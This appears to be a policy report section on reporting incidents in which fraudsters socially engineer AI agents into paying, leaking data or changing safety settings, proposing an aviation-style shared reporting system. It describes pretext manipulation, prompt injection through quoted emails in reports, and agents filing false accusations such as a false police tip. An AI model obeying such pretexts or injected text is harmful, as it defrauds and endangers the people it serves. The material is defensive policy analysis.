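The Act requires manufacturers to report an exploited vulnerability even without proof of harm. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. An agent's tendency to trust someone posing as a finance lead could meet that definition, so the manufacturer might have to report the blocked payment. But if every agent can sometimes be persuaded, this reading would make each successful lie reportable, which legislators probably did not intend. Many agents are also purely online services, which the Act covers only when they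 form part of a product.

In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require organisations in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. This requirement begins only when a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for finishing it. All 50 states have breach-notification laws, most of which apply when an outsider obtains specified data such as Social Security numbers.

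### Four outcomes compared

The table applies these rules to four results of social manipulation. In the first two, the purchasing agent releases a €48,000 payment, which the bank blocks in only one case. In the third, a customer-service agent sends a customer's bank details to an impostor. In the fourth, an agent raises the pump's alarm limit at an impostor's request, the pump later breaks, and a worker goes to hospital. The table also includes US workplace law, because it requires employers to report a hospital admission within 24 hours and a death within eight hours. Each row assumes that the rule covers the organisation's location and sector.

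| Rule | Who reports | Blocked payment | Lost payment | Leaked personal data | Injury at a plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies' practices (voluntary) | Organisation running the agent | Outside the definition | Outside the definition | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | No | No, since the agent is not high-risk | Only for a high-risk system, if the leak breaches fundamental-rights obligations | Only for a high-risk system, if the injury is serious |
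| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a highly capable general-purpose model | No | Unlikely | Possibly | Possibly, if the injury is serious |
| California and New York laws | Developer of a frontier model | No | No | No | Doubtful |
| NIS2 | Organisation in a covered sector | Unlikely | Only if the loss is large enough | Only if the damage is considerable | Possibly |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer of the product | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
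| CIRCIA, once in effect | Organisation in a critical sector | No | Unlikely | Only if substantial | Possibly |
| GDPR | Organisation responsible for the data | No | Usually no | Yes, unless a risk to people is unlikely | No |
| US workplace-safety rules | Employer | No | No | No | Yes |

Authorities are therefore most likely to hear about a leak or a hospital admission. Probably nobody reports a blocked payment or the altered account number that the fraudster left behind.

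The lost payment may appear in official statistics without anyone recognising it as an AI event. Payment companies in the EU must send fraud figures to their national authorities, including a category for cases where a fraudster manipulated the payer into ordering a payment. These figures don't show whether the fraudster deceived a clerk or an AI agent.

Even the mandatory reports would often omit the manipulation. A GDPR notification has to describe the nature of the breach, the people and records affected, the likely consequences and the organisation's response. A company could meet most of these requirements by writing "agent disclosed customer data to an unauthorised person", without mentioning the false identity. An employer reporting an injury would describe the worker and the pump. Authorities would learn little from these reports about how to protect other agents from similar manipulation.

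Reports can also come late despite short deadlines, because most deadlines start only when the organisation becomes aware of the event. In three 2026 incidents described by TechRadar, a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies. Gradual manipulation could be at least as hard to notice as these incidents, in which the agents were not deceived by a pretext. A company could therefore meet its legal deadline and still have no logs left to examine.

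### What NIST plans next

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants and published the results in Internal Report 8621. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a plan to update Special Publication 800-61, NIST's main incident response guide. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

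This division could make persuasion hard to place, as the October definitions do. For a single case, a deployer would need Part A to investigate the fraudster and Part B to examine why the deception worked on the agent. It would help if NIST used a manipulated agent as a worked example in both parts.

Some of NIST's planned work would be useful however it classifies these cases. NIST intends to examine how logging should change for AI, and may update its log-management guide. It also plans to examine what technical evidence and context organisations should include when they share or report incidents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, workshop participants recommended common formats for documenting and reporting incidents. They also wanted stronger contract terms on when vendors must notify customers. They discussed containing an agent by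 restricting its permissions and revoking its credentials, because isolating one computer may not contain an agent that can reach many connected services.

The participants did not resolve how to preserve prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators while protecting the sensitive information in them. NIST also plans a community of interest where organisations could share lessons and run practice exercises. MeriTalk reports that the road map sets no deadlines for the proposed guidance.

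## What could shared reporting of these events look like?

Under existing rules, a company would rarely have to report a manipulation that a barrier stopped, and it would have no regular way to warn the next target. US airlines had a similar problem in 1974. As NASA (2021) recounts, a United Airlines crew misunderstood air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport. The pilots told their company, but it had no way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

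Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others have been able to report safety problems in confidence to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976. The system had received more than two million reports by the end of 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. People who propose shared reporting for AI often cite it as a model, but parts of it would not work for companies that build or use agents.

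### Seven design choices

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting systems in nine US industries and presents a framework of seven design choices. The industries are nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The last column below is a proposal for manipulated agents, not one of the paper's findings.

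| Choice | Options | Proposal for manipulated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning about safety, or holding companies accountable | Learning |
| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, employees, companies, outsiders, governments | Deployers, their staff, vendors and banks report to a neutral body |
| Type of event | Safety, rights or security | Any manipulation of an agent |
| Level of harm | Hazards, exposure to hazards, near misses, harm | Near misses and realised incidents, with attempts only as totals |
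| Compulsion | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary, alongside existing legal duties |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| Follow-up | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Warnings, a public record and feedback on fixes |

A reporting system's purpose affects most of the other design choices. People are less likely to admit a mistake to someone who can fine them for it, so Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for learning and accountability. Reporting for accountability can also work. Kesari (2023), which they cite, found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. But such laws give companies little reason to report near misses, such as an agent almost paying a fraudster.

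A reporting system also collects more information if several parties can report. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the US regulator's reporting systems. Air traffic staff filed 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. Similarly, a bank could add what it knows about a payment to a report from the agent's deployer. Vendors also need a way to forward reports they receive from customers. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. A business whose agent misbehaves may likewise tell only the vendor.

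Limiting the reporting system to incidents that caused losses would exclude most of the potential lessons. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm.

Wei and Heim left out security incidents, in which outsiders compromise an AI system, so their lessons apply only partly here. They note that sharing information about safety hazards is essential for learning, but that sharing details of security weaknesses carries risks. A report about a manipulated agent can contain both kinds of information, which is a reason to show different readers different parts of it.

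### How aviation protects people who report

The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can fine pilots and suspend their licences, but ASRS reports go to NASA, which cannot. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the regulator will not seek the reports, and NASA will not release anything that might reveal who was involved.

The strip at the top of the form has the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA's analysts can use to call with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy. It deletes any other details that could identify the people involved, and later destroys the original report. It also removes the identities of companies (NASA, 2021).

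The stamped strip is valuable to a pilot because the FAA might learn of the same mistake from another source. It could still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it would not impose a fine or suspension if all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot lacks competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
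- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it

This protection excludes accidents and crimes. NASA sends reports of accidents to the FAA and the national accident investigators, and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice, with the identities still in them. The ASRS therefore protects someone who reports a near miss much better than someone who reports a crash.

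Compulsory reporting can coexist with protection for the reporter, as it does in aviation under the European Union's Regulation 376/2014. Staff must report listed types of serious occurrence within 72 hours and can report others voluntarily. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the regulation combines this duty with mandatory removal of identities and a "just culture", in which employers and authorities do not punish staff for honest mistakes but can punish gross negligence and deliberate violations.

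The regulation also protects staff from their employers. The UK's retained version, in *Article 16 Protection of the information source*, bars employers from penalising staff for what a reporter disclosed, whether those staff filed the report or are only mentioned in it. Exceptions include wilful misconduct and severe disregard of an obvious risk. A clerk who carelessly approved a fraudulent account would probably fear an employer more than a regulator, so this protection may be more relevant to deployers than the FAA's waiver is.

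### What would not transfer to AI companies

The ASRS sends reports of crimes to prosecutors with the reporter's name attached. If an AI version copied this rule, its host would have to do the same with almost every report about a fraud, because defrauding a company through its agent is a crime. That would defeat the purpose of the system. An AI version could limit the rule to crimes by the reporter.

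Deployers also lack the main incentive the ASRS gives pilots, who may keep a licence by reporting. The pump manufacturer has no licence for its purchasing agent, and probably no authority would fine it for a payment the bank blocked. It has more reason to worry about lawsuits, customers and its insurer. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit obtain evidence. That is weaker evidence than a rise in actual reports, and only lawmakers could give deployers this protection.

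Anonymity is also harder, because the model and its version strongly affect whether a manipulation works, but naming the model identifies its developer. A record that names the model and hides the deployer would protect the company that suffered the embarrassing loss, but give the developer a reason to oppose the reporting system. Hiding both would make the record much less useful.

The experience of US railways suggests that a trusted host isn't enough to get companies to take part. NASA also runs a confidential system for them, modelled on the ASRS, but only 23 of 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim expect participation to be difficult in AI too, since developers compete closely and have been reluctant to share technical details. The FAA also runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist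 in the AI industry.

Deployers may be easier to recruit into shared reporting than developers. For example, two pump manufacturers compete for customers, but both lose if a fraudster can reuse the same story on their agents.

### Who could run it?

A regulator could require reports and act on them. By one estimate, manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the main US database of problems with medical products, because the law requires it. But companies can exploit vague rules. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that responded to investigations by denying that defects existed or affected safety, although one later recalled vehicles for the same defects. Regulators may also avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. New rules would also add to an existing burden, since 22 US federal agencies already had at least 45 requirements to report cybersecurity incidents.

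A neutral body is easier to trust because it has no power to punish, but it can't order anyone to fix a problem. NASA depends on airports, manufacturers and the FAA to act on its warnings, and on the FAA for funding. NIST could play a similar role for AI because it doesn't regulate the industry. But its current call for voluntary reports covers agents that acted without instructions, so it would probably exclude the manipulated purchasing agent.

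An industry group can start sharing reports without waiting for legislation. The Frontier Model Forum already runs an information exchange among its members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) under an agreement from March 2025. Its May 2026 issue brief describes three categories of shared information: weaknesses in models, threats against them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for specified safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving safeguards.

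The Frontier Model Forum reports in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) that its members have exchanged vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and that this has helped them improve their systems. This is the Forum's own account, and it includes no count of reports or example of a specific fix.

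A pretext that fooled many agents could count as a weakness the members should tell each other about. But the pump manufacturer isn't a member, and the Forum deliberately limits the exchange to the most serious risks of frontier AI. It plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. The Forum drew the last section's distinction between reporting and sharing in slides for a NIST workshop, where it also said that it has no role in mandatory reporting.

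MITRE, the American non-profit behind the catalogue of attack patterns mentioned earlier, launched an AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024. Organisations can submit incidents through a website, and trusted contributors receive anonymised data. This is closer to what a deployer needs, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that MITRE's work covers AI systems in general and lacks details specific to agents.

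A neutral host could receive the reports, and industry groups could distribute the warnings. Companies in sectors such as banking and energy already exchange warnings about cyberattacks through information sharing and analysis centres. A pump manufacturer is more likely to read a warning from its own sector's centre than to search a general AI database. This arrangement is untested for manipulated agents, and a regulator would still need to deal with companies that ignore serious dangers.

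### One report from intake to fix

NASA has used the practices in the middle column below on a large scale. The changes on the right are proposals.

| Stage | Tested in aviation | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | A form with a returnable identity strip | A secret case number for later additions |
| Check | Two analysts screen each report within five working days | Same-day screening of frauds still under way |
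| Duplicates | Analysts combine reports of the same event | They also link separate events by the same fraudster |
| Warning | NASA alerts organisations that can correct the hazard | The host also warns other possible targets |
| Record | NASA publishes selected reports without identities and destroys the originals | The deployer keeps its own evidence |
| Feedback | Recipients of alerts describe what they found or changed | The deployer also tests whether the fix works |

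Suppose the pump manufacturer's clerk sends the short form on the day the bank blocks the €48,000 payment. An analyst confirms that the company exists and calls the clerk to ask whether the three emails arrived in an existing thread. Five working days would be too slow here, because the whole fraud took two days.

After NASA returns the identity strip, it can no longer contact the reporter. That may be acceptable for a single near collision, but a false account number left in a supplier's record could cause a loss weeks later. With a secret case number, the manufacturer could add that loss to its report, and the host would not need to keep the manufacturer's name.

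The bank also reports the payment, and the host combines the two reports because they describe one event. A valve maker then reports that someone posing as the same supplier's finance lead tried to redirect its payments to the same account. The same fraudster is probably behind this second event, so the host links it to the first but counts it separately. Combining them would make a campaign against many companies look like a single fraud.

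The host calls the supplier on an independently obtained number before naming it in a warning, because someone could file a false report to make customers stop paying an honest company. The host then tells the supplier about the impostor and alerts the receiving bank to the account. It warns other deployers that someone is asking agents to change suppliers' bank details, and advises them to confirm any change by phone. The warning does not include the emails.

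Warnings should probably be rare enough that people keep reading them. By the end of 2023, NASA had sent 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

Feedback shows reporters that their effort led to something. After an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport in 2023, the airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so nobody would mistake the area for an active part of the airfield. An alert about Charlotte airport led to the finding that a controller had given a crew incorrect instructions. The pump manufacturer might report that its software now blocks payments to new accounts until an employee has called the supplier. It could then replay the original emails against the changed system, with simulated payments, and send the host the result.

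### What each reader would see

The public needs to know what kinds of manipulation succeed, but not the details that would identify a company or help someone repeat the fraud. Other deployers and developers need enough detail to protect their own agents, and should get it only after the host has vetted them. Investigators may need everything. An October 2026 opinion article in Eurasia Review proposes a similar division, with public summaries and confidential technical reports.

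| Information | Public | Vetted peers | Investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic, outcome and barrier | Broad categories | Detailed categories | Full account |
| Pretext | Type only | Summary without reusable wording | Original messages |
| Model and software | Model family, once a fix or deadline has passed | Exact versions | Exact versions and settings |
| Deployer's name | No | No | Yes |
| Sender's addresses and receiving account | No | Only if needed to block a current fraud | Yes |
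| System prompt and trajectory | No | Relevant permissions only | Yes |
| Fix | Short description | Description and test results | Evidence of the change and the tests |

Investigators could request the material in the right-hand column from the deployer or developer, so the host would not need to store it. Ezell and colleagues similarly recommend keeping some evidence outside the report. The addresses also need careful handling, because the fraudster may have used an innocent person's hacked mailbox.

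Removing names isn't always enough to hide a company. Eleven tactics, five channels, four steps on the outcome scale and ten industries make 2,200 possible combinations. If the host published all four details for 500 reports, many would have a combination no other report shared, and a competitor might recognise the company. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore recommend avoiding narrative text in standard reports and using categories broad enough to contain several cases. But free text helps readers learn from incidents, so it makes sense to share written summaries only with vetted peers.

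### Objections to sharing

Even broad categories could help attackers. If a public record showed that a particular model is easy to deceive with false authority, fraudsters would know which model to target and how. The host could withhold the model's name until its developer has had time to respond, as security researchers often do with software flaws. But Wei and Heim note that developers can't fix failures in a model as easily as they patch ordinary software. A complete fix might never come, so a fixed deadline would be better than waiting for one. Deployers can also add a barrier, such as a phone call to the supplier, before the model improves.

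Reports may also expose trade secrets and personal data, though deployers can leave out much of the sensitive material, including system prompts and full emails. The Forum's legal and technical arrangements are evidence that competitors can share some information while protecting intellectual property and complying with competition law, but thousands of deployers with smaller legal departments may not be able to do the same.

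Liability is harder to address. If the pump manufacturer reports that its agent could change an account without any check, an unpaid supplier might use the report in court. Lawmakers could keep the report out of court without protecting the underlying facts, so the supplier could still obtain the emails and bank records. This would resemble the ASRS, where the FAA can act on a violation it learns about from another source. Broader protection might let companies conceal negligence. Product manufacturers have already used confidential settlements to keep defects from the public. Wei and Heim also warn that firms afraid of litigation may keep fewer records, which would make any later incident harder to explain.

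The Forum also warns that companies will limit what they share if joining a voluntary exchange exposes them to mandatory reporting requirements. Before the exchange begins, lawmakers would need to settle which duties apply. Their decision should not excuse a company from reporting a data leak that the law already requires it to report.

The host could also receive more reports than it can handle. NASA received an average of 408 reports per working day in 2023, roughly as many as it received in a month when the programme began. It puts every report into a broad category but selects only some for detailed analysis. An AI host could do the same, and could accept monthly totals instead of individual reports for attempts that agents resisted. The burden of reporting may be a bigger problem for small companies. Eurasia Review's article suggests common templates and shared testing facilities to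 reduce the cost.

### Attacks through the reporting system

Pustozerova and colleagues raised the risk that attackers could provoke incidents to extract confidential information. They would gain less from this if reporting were voluntary, because the victim could decide what to share or decline to report. Limiting the number of fields in a report also helps, since a company under pressure to explain itself may otherwise include more than it needs to.

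Even if the host publishes only totals, an attacker may be able to work out who filed a report. Suppose the host publishes a count only when a category contains at least five reports. An attacker files four fake reports of manipulated voice agents at water companies. If the next table shows five, the attacker knows exactly one other report exists and may be able to guess which company filed it. Verifying reporters would make this attack harder. The host could also use differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures so that no single report changes them much. The noise would make small counts less accurate, and most counts would be small in the early years.

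Reports can also contain instructions that manipulate the AI systems reading them. If a deployer accurately quotes a malicious email, an AI system that reads the report could follow the email's instructions. A fraudster could also file a report written to influence the host's AI system. If that system can send alerts or open confidential files, a single report might trigger a false warning or leak details of another company's case.

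The host should therefore treat every report as untrusted text. It could keep quoted messages out of the system that sorts reports, and give that system no access to confidential files or tools for sending messages. An employee would approve each warning. The system could still sort a report wrongly, but it couldn't publish anything by itself. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that someone could hide protected information in a report that looks ordinary, and that longer reports leave more room to do so.

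### Reports filed by agents

Reporting by agents is still only a proposal, but an agent could file a report itself, perhaps within seconds of noticing something suspicious. It reads every message in a conversation, whereas a clerk may see only the payment. Agents could also report each other. If a company runs an agent on its own computers, no outside provider can monitor it, but the agents that deal with it might notice unusual requests.

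The largest gap is that an agent can't report a deception it hasn't noticed. If the purchasing agent believed the sender was genuine, it would have had nothing to report. Agents would mostly report the manipulations they resisted, so their reports would make them look harder to fool than they are.

Agents can also make false accusations, as in the invented emergency in *Agents of Chaos* and the tip to the Philadelphia police. A manipulator could cause one by persuading an agent that an honest supplier is a fraudster. Agents could also file many convincing false reports with almost no effort. A host could require each agent to have a registered identity linked to a responsible company, and limit how many reports the agent can file.

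Reporting would be safer if the agent drafted the report and an employee checked it against the bank's records before sending it. Ordinary software could separately send the host a monthly count of blocked payments, which wouldn't depend on the agent recognising that someone had deceived it. In an emergency, the agent could stop its own payments and alert the employee without contacting the host.
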